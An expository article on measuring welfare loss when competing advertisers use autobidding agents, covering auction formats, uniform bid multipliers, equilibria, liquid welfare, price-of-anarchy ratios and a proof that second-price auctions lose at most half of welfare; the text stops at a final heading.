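# Measuring welfare loss when every principal deploys its own learning agent

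## How software agents bid for advertisers

Websites, search engines and social networks sell much of their advertising space by auction, with a separate auction for each viewing, and software does most of the bidding. An advertiser gives a goal and some limits to a program called an *autobidder*, which uses them to set a bid in each auction. The advertiser is the *principal*, the person or firm for which the autobidder acts as agent. Competing advertisers use their own autobidders.

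Even when each of these agents does its job well, the advertisers as a group can get less value from the ad space than they could have. This happens when a slot goes to a firm that gains little from it instead of one that would have gained a lot. Economists and computer scientists have measured this loss unusually precisely in ad auctions, because the auction rules are explicit and an agent's instructions can be written in a few lines of algebra.

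### From page load to ad

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how an ad slot is sold when someone opens a news site. The publisher tells a supply-side platform (a firm that sells space for publishers) that a slot is free, and a cookie identifies the reader. The supply-side platform may add what it knows about the reader's behaviour and demographics before it passes the offer to an ad exchange, which holds the auction. Demand-side platforms, acting for advertisers, decide whether to bid and how much. The winner's ad then appears without the reader noticing the process.

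An opportunity to show an ad is called an *impression*. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) reports that exchanges run these auctions billions of times a day and that Alphabet's advertising income in 2024 was roughly $265 billion. The chain of firms can also be much shorter, because Meta and Google have been taking over both the selling and the buying side.

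The advertiser gives instructions to a software agent, which bids in each auction. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru et al., 2024) lists the usual instructions. The oldest is to get as many clicks as possible on chosen keywords within a daily budget. With a target cost per acquisition, the agent tries to get as many sales or sign-ups as possible while keeping their average cost at or below a set amount, such as $20. With a target return on ad spend, the agent also considers how much each sale is worth.

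The agent first predicts how likely a particular person on a particular page is to click or buy. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* lists some of the signals used in this prediction, including the time of day, the device, the location, the browser and the exact words of the search. The agent multiplies the predicted chance of a sale by what a sale is worth to the advertiser to get the impression's value, then turns that value into a bid.

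### How much bidding is automatic, and who runs the agents

Reliable figures on how much ad bidding is automated are hard to find. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025) write in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* that autobidders manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic, citing a 2024 paper by Deng and colleagues. According to Google's internal data from March and April 2021, more than 80% of its advertisers used automated bidding. That figure is five years old, and because it counts small and large advertisers equally, it doesn't measure the share of spending that goes through automated bidding.

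The dollar figures are more recent but cover less of the industry. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) gives an annual run-rate of over $75 billion for its Advantage+ end-to-end tools. Meta's ad revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so Advantage+ accounts for a little under a third. The run-rate was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), which describes Advantage+ as a bundle that automates the choice of audience, placement and budget. Advertisers can automate bidding without automating all three, so automatic bidding probably accounts for at least a third of Meta's ad revenue. A report covered by Search Engine Land found that 62% of Google Shopping spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 went to Performance Max, a campaign type in which Google's software sets the bids and picks the placements. The share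 of spending that uses automatic bidding across the whole industry is presumably well above half, but none of these figures measures it directly.

In both Advantage+ and Performance Max, the company selling the ad space also runs the agent. Third parties run autobidders too, and some advertisers combine the two. Google, for example, lets an advertiser use an outside tool to adjust the bidding parameters while Google's own software sets each bid. Where the platform does everything, one company writes the auction rules, collects the payments and bids for competing firms. The basic theory sets aside this obvious conflict of interest and assumes that each agent does what its principal asked.

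### Four auction formats

A shoe shop would gain $4 from an impression and a hat shop would gain $3. Suppose at first that each shop bids what it would gain.

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. The shoe shop wins an impression worth $4 to it and pays $3, so it comes out $1 ahead. No other bid would do better, because the shop's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Any bid above $3 gives the same result, and any bid below $3 loses the impression. An auction is *truthful* if a bidder who maximises value minus payment, and has no other limits, does best by bidding its true value.

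In a *first-price auction* the winner pays its own bid. The shoe shop now pays $4 and gains nothing. It would also have won with a bid of $3.01, which gives it a reason to shade its bid downwards. The hat shop has the same reason, so how much each shop should shade its bid depends on what it expects the other to bid.

A page of search results has several slots, which the *generalised second-price auction* (GSP) fills in order of bid. Each winner pays the next bid down, scaled to the worth of the slot. Suppose the top slot is worth an advertiser's full value and the lower slot half that, since fewer people look at it. The shoe shop pays the hat shop's bid of $3 for the top slot, which is worth $4 to it, and the hat shop gets the lower slot for free because no bid is below its own. Unlike the single-slot second-price auction, GSP is not truthful. If the shoe shop had bid $2, it would have got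 the lower slot, worth $2 to it, for free, and gained $2 instead of $1.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction* (VCG) charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Without the shoe shop, the hat shop would get the top slot, worth $3 to it, instead of the lower slot, worth $1.50. The shoe shop therefore pays the $1.50 difference and gains $2.50, more than the $2 it could gain from the lower slot, so it has no reason to bid anything but its true value. With only one slot for sale, GSP and VCG are both the same as a second-price auction.

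| Format | Slots | Shoe shop pays | Hat shop pays | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1 | $3.00 | nothing | yes |
| First-price | 1 | $4.00 | nothing | no |
| Generalised second-price | 2 | $3.00 | nothing | no |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 2 | $1.50 | nothing | yes |

Second-price rules and their generalisations were the norm for most of the industry's history. Then the exchanges that sell display ads, such as those on news sites, moved to first-price auctions. Google's exchange switched in September 2019, as Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues recount, and Twitter followed in 2020 for mobile apps. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call first-price the dominant format in display exchanges today. The older rules are still in use. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes second-price pricing as widely adopted, and *Complexity of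 Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) studies autobidders in a generalised second-price (GSP) auction.

### The agent's problem

Write vⱼ for the value of impression j to the advertiser and pⱼ for its price, and let xⱼ be 1 if the agent wins the impression and 0 if it does not. In the general form that Aggarwal and colleagues use, the agent bids so as to

- maximise Σ xⱼ(vⱼ − λpⱼ),
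- keeping Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B (the budget),
- and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ · Σ xⱼpⱼ (the *return-on-spend constraint*).

The last line requires the total value won to be at least τ times the total payment. If value means sales revenue, τ = 4 requires at least four dollars of revenue for each dollar spent. A target cost of $20 per sale fits the same line if value is the number of sales and τ = 1/20.

The parameter λ is the weight the agent gives to money it does not have to spend. At λ = 1 the agent is a *utility maximiser*, the standard model in economics, and maximises value minus payment. At λ = 0 it is a *value maximiser*, which wins as much value as its limits allow and does not count unspent money as a gain. Values of λ in between give hybrids of the two.

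Value maximisation is close to how advertising departments work. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives two reasons. First, firms often fix a budget and then try to get as much reach from it as they can. Second, a utility maximiser needs a dollar value for each click or impression, which is often impossible to give precisely, whereas a goal such as "as many sales as you can get at $20 each" doesn't require one.

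An example with four impressions shows the difference. The auction is second-price, there is no budget limit, and τ = 1, so total value must at least cover total payment.

| Impression | Value | Highest rival bid | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $4 | 2.50 |
| B | $6 | $5 | 1.20 |
| C | $4 | $6 | 0.67 |
| D | $2 | $8 | 0.25 |

A utility maximiser buys A and B for $9 and is $7 ahead. A value maximiser also buys C, paying $6 for something worth $4. It is still within its limit because A was a bargain, and it now has $20 of value for $15. It doesn't buy D, because that would bring the total to $22 of value for $23.

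### Why one multiplier is enough in a truthful auction

The value maximiser in the example took the impressions in order of value per dollar and stopped at a cutoff. This is equivalent to buying impression j whenever its price pⱼ is below k·vⱼ, where vⱼ is its value and k is fixed. In a second-price auction, the agent can follow this rule without knowing any prices in advance by bidding k·vⱼ for every impression. It wins exactly the impressions whose price is below its bid, and pays the rival's bid for each. With k = 2, the bids in the example are $20, $12, $8 and $4, which win A, B and C and lose D. Bidding the same multiple of value in every auction is called *uniform bidding*, and k is the *bid multiplier*.

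The general formula comes from putting a price on each limit. Let β be the extra value the agent could win if its budget were one dollar larger, and ρ the extra value it could win if the return-on-spend constraint had one more dollar of slack. (These are the dual variables, or shadow prices, of the optimisation.) Buying impression j brings in vⱼ − λpⱼ directly. It uses up pⱼ of budget, at a cost of β·pⱼ. It also changes the slack in the return constraint by vⱼ/τ − pⱼ, and each dollar of that is worth ρ. The purchase is worth making when the sum of the three is positive, which rearranges to

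pⱼ < vⱼ · (1 + ρ/τ) / (λ + β + ρ).

The fraction is the same for every impression, so it is the bid multiplier. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that in a truthful auction, an agent bidding this way with the right shadow prices wins the same impressions as if it had chosen the best set with all the prices available in advance. The match can be rough when there are only a few impressions, because the best set may include a fraction of one, but this hardly matters over a large number. Their τ is the reciprocal of the one used here, a cost per unit of value.

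A utility maximiser with no limits has a multiplier of 1 and bids its true value. A binding budget lowers the multiplier to 1/(1 + β), so the agent bids less than its value. A value maximiser with only a return target has a multiplier of 1/τ + 1/ρ. At τ = 1 this is always above 1, so the agent bids more than its value, even though the auction is designed to make bidding one's true value the best policy.

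In practice nobody hands the agent β and ρ. It estimates them from past data and corrects them as the money goes out.

### Why it can fail in a first-price auction

In the same four auctions under first-price rules, with the same rival bids, a uniform bidder pays k times the value of everything it wins, so with a return target of 1, k can be at most 1. At k = 1, the value maximiser wins A and B, worth $16, and pays $16. An agent free to set each bid separately could bid a cent above the rival on A, B and C and get $20 of value for about $15.

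A utility maximiser also does badly. With a multiplier just over 0.4, it wins A for about $4 and gains $6. To win B as well, it needs a multiplier of 0.83, which raises the price of A to $8.33 and cuts the total gain to $2.67. Separate bids would have earned $7. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which one multiplier scales the bids in every auction, so raising it to win a contested impression also raises the price of everything the agent was already winning.

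Agents use a single multiplier across auctions, even where separate bids could do better. Setting separate bids well requires forecasting each rival bid, and platforms put far more work into estimating values than into making those forecasts. One advertiser may also enter millions of auctions a day, each lasting milliseconds. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the best bid under uncertainty is also a complicated, non-linear function of value. Much of the theory therefore keeps uniform bidding, the use of a single multiplier, as a description of what agents do. For example, *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) has the platform give each advertiser a multiplier between 0 and 1.

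### Nash equilibrium

The best multiplier for one agent depends on the multipliers of all the others. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent could better serve its own principal's objective, within that principal's limits, by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for the principals as a group. The *price of anarchy* measures how far the worst equilibrium falls short of the best achievable outcome.

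An equilibrium need not exist. Suppose two utility maximisers compete in two first-price auctions, each bidding its values times a single multiplier. One firm values impression A at $10 and B at $6, while its rival values only B, also at $6. When the rival bids low, the firm raises its multiplier slightly and wins both impressions. The rival outbids it on B, the firm responds, and the multipliers climb. At 0.375, the firm earns (1 − 0.375) × $16 = $10 from winning both, which is no more than it would earn by cutting its multiplier to almost nothing and winning only A. Beyond that point, it stops competing for B. The rival, now unopposed, lowers its bid, and the firm raises its multiplier to win B again.

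Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that a market can still lack an equilibrium even when the definition lets each agent fall somewhat short of its best choice. They also prove that deciding whether a given market has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. They distinguish this equilibrium from the "pacing equilibrium" common in work on ad budgets, in which a market-clearing condition ties each agent's spending to its budget and fixes its multiplier, so agents don't choose multipliers strategically. A pacing equilibrium always exists in first-price auctions. Even when an equilibrium exists, real agents may not reach it. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* cites earlier work in which even simple rules for adjusting bids never settled down and kept returning close to where they had been.

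## Choosing the welfare measure and the benchmark

Principals can end up with almost nothing even when their agents share their goals exactly and always pick the best action available. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* for a simple kind of game, the *delegation game*, in which each principal hands its decision to one agent and only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' actions gives a payoff to every agent and a separate payoff to every principal, so an agent's payoffs may differ from its principal's.

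Suppose two firms each have an agent that can either hold back or push. Each agent's only objective is its own firm's payoff. The payoffs are shown below, with Firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2's agent holds back | Firm 2's agent pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's agent holds back | $99, $99 | $0, $100 |
| Firm 1's agent pushes | $100, $0 | $1, $1 |

Pushing earns an agent's firm one dollar more, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore push, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each firm gets $1 instead of the $99 it could have had. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Sourbut and colleagues use in their proof. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average payoff is x/2 at their equilibrium and 1 − x/2 at the best outcome, where x can be as small as one likes. The table uses x = 0.02, with payoffs multiplied by 100.

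Both agents are already perfectly obedient and skilful, so improving either trait would not help these firms. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

### Control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues use *control* for the relation between a principal and its own agent, and *cooperation* for the relation among the agents. Both depend on alignment (whether preferences agree) and capability (how well the agents act on their preferences), which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

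| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's; 1 if identical, 0 if opposite | How far the agent gets from its worst possible reply to the others towards its best |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's; 1 if identical | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close |

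In the two-firm example, control is perfect. If the agents could also close half the gap between the equilibrium and the best outcome, the average payoff would rise from $1 to $50.

The paper's example has two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a seafront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the seafront, and loses some of that if the other car takes the same road. One passenger would prefer the seafront, so that car has a control problem, and its alignment with its passenger is only 1/3 on a simple version of the measure. The cars also have a cooperation problem, because both take the motorway and score 3 each, although splitting up would give them an average of 4.

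Bringing the agents' preferences closer together does not always solve the cooperation problem, as Sourbut and colleagues show with the Traveller's Dilemma. In one version, two agents each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both principals receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the principal whose agent named the higher one pays $2 to the other. The principals' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so their interests are almost the same. But each agent gains by naming $1 less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name $2. As the number of possible choices grows, the agents' collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

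These are worst cases. In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures when the other three stayed at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, perhaps because agents can coordinate fairly easily when there are so few outcomes.

Most autobidding theory assumes that principals control their agents perfectly, so any welfare loss in it comes from a failure of cooperation. The size of the measured loss depends on which quantities we add up, which benchmark we compare the total with, and which outcome we evaluate.

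### Why ordinary welfare fails

Adding up payoffs requires a common unit. An agent can rank every outcome as its principal does and still score them on a different scale. Agents that cooperate perfectly to maximise the sum of their own scores may then favour the wrong principal. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the outcome is still Pareto efficient (no principal could do better without another doing worse), but it need not give the principals the largest total payoff.

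Auction theorists measure welfare in money, usually as *social welfare*, the sum of what the bidders' winnings are worth to them. Payments cancel out because they only move money from bidders to the seller.

Social welfare gives odd results when bidders have budgets. Suppose a jeweller would gain $1,000 from an impression but has only $5 to spend, while a bakery would gain $50 and has $50. An auction that sells to the bakery loses 95% of the best possible social welfare. If the jeweller's gain were $1 million, the loss would be nearly 100%. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) uses a similar pair of bidders to introduce the problem.

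No truthful auction can avoid it. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) sketches a proof, which it calls folklore. In the proof, n bidders with $1 each compete for one divisible good.

1. Suppose an auction guarantees a share 1/α of the best possible social welfare. It must then give about 1/α of the good to any bidder who reports a large enough value.
2. Any bidder can make such a report, and doing so costs at most $1 more. For honest bidding to remain the best policy, a bidder whose true value is very large must get nearly 1/α of the good anyway.
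3. If all n bidders have very large values, n shares of nearly 1/α must fit into one good. So α cannot be less than n.

By this measure, no truthful auction can guarantee more than the 1/n achieved by giving the whole good to a random bidder for free. Researchers had mostly used Pareto efficiency instead, but an outcome is either efficient or not, so Pareto efficiency can't measure how much welfare a market loses.

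### Liquid welfare

Dobzinski and Paes Leme proposed counting each bidder's value only up to its budget. If vᵢ is what bidder i's winnings are worth to it and Bᵢ is its budget, *liquid welfare* is

Σᵢ min(vᵢ, Bᵢ).

This is the most a seller who knew everything could charge for that allocation. The jeweller now counts for $5 and the bakery for $50, so selling to the bakery is the right choice.

Syrgkanis and Tardos independently proposed liquid welfare under the name "effective welfare", according to *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020). They compared social welfare at equilibrium with the best liquid welfare, which is a weaker test. If the jeweller won the impression, social welfare would be $1,000 and the best liquid welfare $50, so the comparison would show no loss. A guarantee for liquid welfare has to compare liquid welfare at equilibrium with the best liquid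 welfare.

A return target also limits what an advertiser can pay. An advertiser that wins total value Vᵢ, and requires τᵢ dollars of value per dollar spent, can pay at most Vᵢ/τᵢ. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore write liquid welfare as

Σᵢ min(Bᵢ, Vᵢ/τᵢ).

Suppose a shoe shop requires $4 of sales per dollar spent and has a budget of $60, while a hat shop requires $2 per dollar and has a budget of $80. The auctioneer then moves one impression from the shoe shop, where it would bring in $100 of sales, to the hat shop, where it brings in $40.

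| | Sales won | Sales ÷ target | Budget | Liquid value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop, before | $400 | $100 | $60 | $60 |
| Hat shop, before | $90 | $45 | $80 | $45 |
| Shoe shop, after | $300 | $75 | $60 | $60 |
| Hat shop, after | $130 | $65 | $80 | $65 |

Total sales fall from $490 to $430, but liquid welfare rises from $105 to $125. The shoe shop had already won more than its budget could pay for, so the lost impression doesn't reduce its liquid value.

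*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) uses the same formula for an agent's liquid value whether the agent maximises value, utility or something in between. This allows comparisons between markets with different kinds of agents.

The seller's revenue cannot exceed liquid welfare, because no advertiser pays more than its limits allow. The two are equal when every agent has reached its budget or its return target. Aggarwal and colleagues note that value maximisers usually reach one of these limits, since they keep buying until a limit stops them. A new auction design that raises liquid welfare by 10% in such a market also makes advertisers pay 10% more in total.

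When outcomes are random, one also has to decide whether to cap each bidder's value at its budget before or after averaging. Suppose a bidder with a budget of $1 has a one-in-ten chance of winning something worth $10. Its average value is $1, and all of that counts if the cap comes after averaging. If the cap comes first, a win counts for only $1 and the average is 10 cents. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, average first, which suits agents whose budgets limit average spending. They cite a result for first-price auctions in which bidders may never exceed their budgets, where capping first makes the worst-case loss grow at least in proportion to the number of bidders.

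### The best fractional or the best whole allocation

The loss also depends on whether the best achievable allocation may split an impression between bidders or, equivalently, give each of them a chance of winning it. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023) gives an example with a single impression. Ten bidders each value it at $10 and have a budget of $1. Giving the impression to one bidder yields liquid welfare of $1. Giving each bidder a one-tenth chance yields an expected value of $1 per bidder, for a total liquid welfare of $10.

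With n bidders, the fractional benchmark, which lets bidders share an item, can exceed the whole-item benchmark by a factor of n. An auction that always picks a single winner therefore has a price of anarchy of at least n against the fractional benchmark, however well the agents bid. When agents in first-price auctions can set each bid separately, Liaw and colleagues find a worst case of n against the fractional benchmark and 2 against the whole-item one.

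This is less of a concern in advertising. The fractional figure also falls to 2 if no impression is worth more to a bidder than its entire budget, which is nearly always true of display ads. Without budgets, the benchmarks are the same, because the best allocation gives each impression to the bidder with the highest ratio of value to return target.

The whole-item benchmark is also flawed, because an equilibrium can exceed it. Kroll and colleagues give an example with eleven bidders, who each value an impression at $10 and can each spend at most $1 on average. One of them always bids $10 but loses every tie. A random draw picks one of the other ten to bid $10 and win. Each of those ten wins a tenth of the time, so on average each pays $1 and receives $1 of value. Nobody can gain by bidding differently, because there is always a rival bid of $10. Liquid welfare is $10, while the best whole-item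 allocation gives $1, so the "price of anarchy" would be 0.1. Kroll and colleagues therefore use the fractional benchmark.

Both benchmarks assume a planner who knows every bidder's value and budget. Dobzinski and Paes Leme prove that no truthful auction of a divisible good can guarantee more than three quarters of the best liquid welfare, even when the budgets are public. So some of a measured loss may come from what the auctioneer doesn't know, and would remain whatever the agents did. Experiments with language-model agents can avoid this problem by comparing the agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users.

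### The worst, best or average outcome

A market can have several equilibria with different levels of welfare. Suppose the shoe shop values impression A at $6 and impression B at $2, while the hat shop values only B, at $4. Both use value maximisers with a return target of 1 and no budget limit, and the auctions are second-price. The best allocation gives A to the shoe shop and B to the hat shop, for a liquid welfare of $10.

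In one equilibrium, the shoe shop's agent bids three times its values and the hat shop's agent bids its true value. The shoe shop wins both impressions and pays $4 for $8 of value, and liquid welfare is $8. The hat shop can't win B without paying $6 for something worth $4, which its return target forbids.

In another equilibrium, the hat shop's agent bids three times its value and the shoe shop's agent bids its true values. The hat shop wins B for $2. The shoe shop would have to pay $12 to win B, more than the $8 that both impressions are worth to it. Liquid welfare is $10.

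The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium, here 10/8 = 1.25. The *price of stability* is the best achievable welfare divided by welfare in the best equilibrium, here 1. The price of anarchy for an auction format is calculated over the worst market as well as the worst equilibrium. For second-price auctions with agents like these it is 2, a loss of up to 50%, although this market can lose only 20%.

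The price of anarchy gives a guarantee that holds whichever equilibrium the agents reach, so nobody has to predict it. But one contrived market can determine the figure for a whole format. The price of stability is more useful if somebody can steer the agents, as a platform that runs all of them perhaps could. The two-firm game that opened this section has only one equilibrium, so both figures are the same, 99. Steering can't reduce the loss in that game. Reducing it would take a change in the payoffs or in what the agents can agree on.

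An average is closer to what principals experience. If the two equilibria in the auction example occurred equally often, the average loss would be 10%. But in a real market nobody knows how often each equilibrium would occur, and the agents may never settle into one. Studies that use data or simulations usually average over markets or rounds of bidding instead, and their results depend on which markets and rounds they include.

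### What liquid welfare leaves out

Liquid welfare counts the people who see the ads only to the extent that advertisers profit from them, so an irritating or misleading ad that sells well counts in full. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (2023) subtracts a cost to the user for each ad, and finds that the standard proof for second-price auctions then fails. Without user costs, the proof shows that the value won plus the payments is at least the best possible welfare. Payments can't exceed the value won, so the value won must be at least half of the best possible welfare. With user costs, welfare is value minus cost, and the proof shows only that value plus payments minus cost is at least the best possible welfare. If the ads were worth $10 to advertisers and cost users $9, welfare would be $1, but the proof would allow the best possible welfare to be as high as $11.

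*Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding* (2025) adds a quality score to advertisers' liquid welfare. The publisher assigns the score based on the type of ad and adjusts it as users report ads. One point of quality counts as much as one unit of advertiser welfare, but the paper calls this a normalisation and does not claim that it reflects quality's monetary value. Any measure that includes users needs such an exchange rate, and the size of the loss will depend on the rate chosen.

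Adding up welfare also hides how the principals share it. In the worse of the two auction equilibria above, the total falls by 20%, but the hat shop loses all of its welfare. A principal deciding whether to trust an autobidder presumably cares more about its own loss than about the total. *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (Deng, Golrezaei, Jaillet and colleagues, 2022) studies guarantees for individual bidders as well as for the total.

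Liquid welfare can also favour bidders with more money. If two firms would each gain $100 from an impression and have budgets of $20 and $50, it favours the firm with $50. If the other firm raised its budget to $60, the best allocation would switch, even though the impression's value to each firm had not changed. Dobzinski and Paes Leme say that it would be "morally repugnant" to allocate hospital beds this way. They defend the measure for online advertising because, they argue, bidders who bring more money keep the market healthy.

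That defence is reasonable for judging how well an ad market works as a business, but weaker for judging how well the agents serve their principals, because a small charity may need each impression more than a large retailer does. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) supports liquid welfare as a benchmark but calls for alternatives to it. Researchers have kept using liquid welfare largely because they can prove results about it that they cannot prove about social welfare.

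### Converting between 2, one half and 50%

Papers report the same welfare loss using different ratios. Liaw and colleagues divide the optimal welfare by the equilibrium welfare, so their figures are 1 or more and higher is worse. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, divide the equilibrium welfare by the optimal welfare, so their figures are 1 or less and lower is worse. They report that a first-price auction of a single item to utility maximisers has a price of anarchy of at least 0.63, meaning that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible welfare. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* likewise gives 1/2 for the second-price auction, where others write 2.

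If P is the optimum divided by the equilibrium, the share of welfare achieved is 1/P and the share lost is 1 − 1/P.

| Optimum ÷ equilibrium | Equilibrium ÷ optimum | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1.58 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 99% |

A figure of "50%" gives the same price of anarchy, P = 2, whether it is the share of welfare achieved or the share lost. Other percentages are ambiguous. For example, "63%" means P = 1.58 if it is the share achieved, but P = 2.7 if it is the share lost. Readers can also misread percentage changes in P. Lowering P from 2 to 1.8 is a 10% reduction, but it raises the guaranteed share of welfare from 50% to about 56%.

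All of these ratios need a meaningful zero. If both firms in the opening example received an extra $100 whatever their agents did, the price of anarchy would fall from 99 to 199/101, or about 1.97, although the agents' choices would matter as much as before. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the shortfall in average welfare by the difference between the average if every principal got its best possible payoff and the average if every principal got its worst. Their measure gives a loss of 98% with or without the extra $100. Liquid welfare has a natural zero, since an advertiser that wins nothing contributes zero, but scores in a game or a simulated negotiation often don't have one.

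## Bounding the loss at equilibrium in a second-price auction

Second-price auctions with value maximisers can lose up to half of the best possible liquid welfare, but no more. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proved this for advertisers with many kinds of spending limit. When advertisers have only return-on-spend targets, the proof takes a few lines.

### The setting

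Each impression has its own second-price auction. The agents use uniform bidding, and the advertisers have return targets but no budgets. Dividing each advertiser's values by its target simplifies the algebra by making every target 1. Each agent must then pay no more in total than the total value it wins, and liquid welfare is the total value that all the agents win.

The best allocation gives each impression to the advertiser that values it most. That advertiser is the *rightful winner*, and an impression is *misallocated* if another advertiser wins it at equilibrium.

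### The proof

The proof rests on three facts.

1. No agent has a reason to use a multiplier below 1. An agent that bids exactly its value never pays more than its value for anything, so it can't miss its target. Bidding less than that can only lose it impressions. The multiplier formula derived earlier agrees, since at a target of 1 it always gives more than 1.
2. The winner of a misallocated impression pays at least what the impression is worth to the rightful winner. The rightful winner bid at least its value and lost, and the price is the highest losing bid.
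3. Total payments are no more than the total value won. This holds for each agent because of its target, so it holds for the sum.

Let W be welfare at equilibrium, S total spending and OPT the best possible welfare. OPT is the sum of C, the value of the correctly allocated impressions, and M, what the misallocated impressions would have been worth to their rightful winners.

- W ≥ C, because the agents that won the correctly allocated impressions received all of that value.
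- S ≥ M, by fact 2.
- Adding these gives W + S ≥ C + M = OPT.
- Since S ≤ W by fact 3, 2W ≥ OPT.

Welfare at equilibrium is therefore at least half of the best possible, and the price of anarchy is at most 2.

Feldman and Shabtai (2020) extend this reasoning to other auctions in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*. If revenue is always at least *a* times the best possible welfare minus *b* times the actual welfare, and bidders as a group never pay more than they gain, then actual welfare is at least a/(1 + b) of the best possible. In the second-price auction above, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the bound is one half.

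### A market that loses almost half

Two advertisers, A and B, compete for two impressions. The example comes from *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021), with specific numbers filled in.

| | Impression 1 | Impression 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A | $100 | $1 |
| Value to B | $0 | $100 |
| A's bid (multiplier 101) | $10,100 | $101 |
| B's bid (multiplier 1) | $0 | $100 |
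| Winner | A | A |
| Price | $0 | $100 |

A wins both impressions and pays $100 for $101 of value, which is within its target. A can't do better because there is nothing left to win, and B can't because it would have to pay $101 for impression 2, which is worth only $100 to it. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Welfare is $101, but it would have been $200 if B had won impression 2. The ratio is 1.98, a loss of 49.5%. The loss would be closer to 50% if impression 2 were worth less to A and A's multiplier were correspondingly higher, so no bound on the ratio better than 2 is possible.

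This market also has a good equilibrium. If B's multiplier were 2, it would bid $200 for impression 2, and A could not afford to outbid it. Each advertiser would win the impression it values most, and welfare would be $200.

But the good equilibrium depends on A not using its slack. A would get $100 of value for nothing, and an agent with that much slack would normally keep raising its bids to see what else it could win. Once A's bid for impression 2 passed $100, B could no longer win it without missing its own target. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) builds this behaviour into its definition of equilibrium. An agent must raise its multiplier until its payments equal the value it wins or it reaches a cap. The paper also lets tied bidders share an impression, which ensures an equilibrium always exists. Under this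 definition, with a cap above 100, A wins both impressions in every equilibrium.

In larger markets, some of these stricter equilibria can be much better than others, but finding a good one is hard. Anagnostides and colleagues combine many pairs like A and B into one market to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a market has an equilibrium with noticeably more than half of the best possible welfare. Even if one platform runs every agent, there is no known fast method for steering them to a good equilibrium in every market.

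### How one impression pays for another

The loss comes from a cross-subsidy. A gets impression 1 for free, so it can spend up to $100 more and still meet its target. Its agent spends all $100 on an impression worth $1, because it doesn't count unspent money as a gain and has no better use for it.

A's average return is $1.01 per dollar, just above its target, but the $100 it spent on impression 2 returned only one cent per dollar. An advertiser that checks only the average would miss this low return.

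Compared with a market in which both agents bid their true values, A gains $1 and B loses $100 of value. The seller's revenue rises from $1 to $100. A platform that sold these impressions and also ran both agents would earn more from the bad outcome.

The cross-subsidy is possible only because the target applies to A's total. If the target applied to each impression separately, neither A nor B could safely bid more than its value, and each impression would go to the bidder who values it most. A would lose $1 of value under this rule, so its agent is right to use the average if A's goal is to win as much value as possible.

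A cross-subsidy can also happen within a single page of search results. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies shopping sites where one retailer can win several slots at once. Suppose ten slots are equally prominent. One retailer has a product worth $10 and nine products worth almost nothing, while its rival has ten products worth $1 each. The first retailer can raise its multiplier until it takes all ten slots at $1 each, using its one good product to pay for the other nine. Welfare is then just over $10, instead of $19 under the best allocation. Dütting and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare in this setting is still 2, under both generalised second-price and VCG rules, if each retailer bids the same multiple of value for all its products.

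### Why utility maximisers avoid this loss

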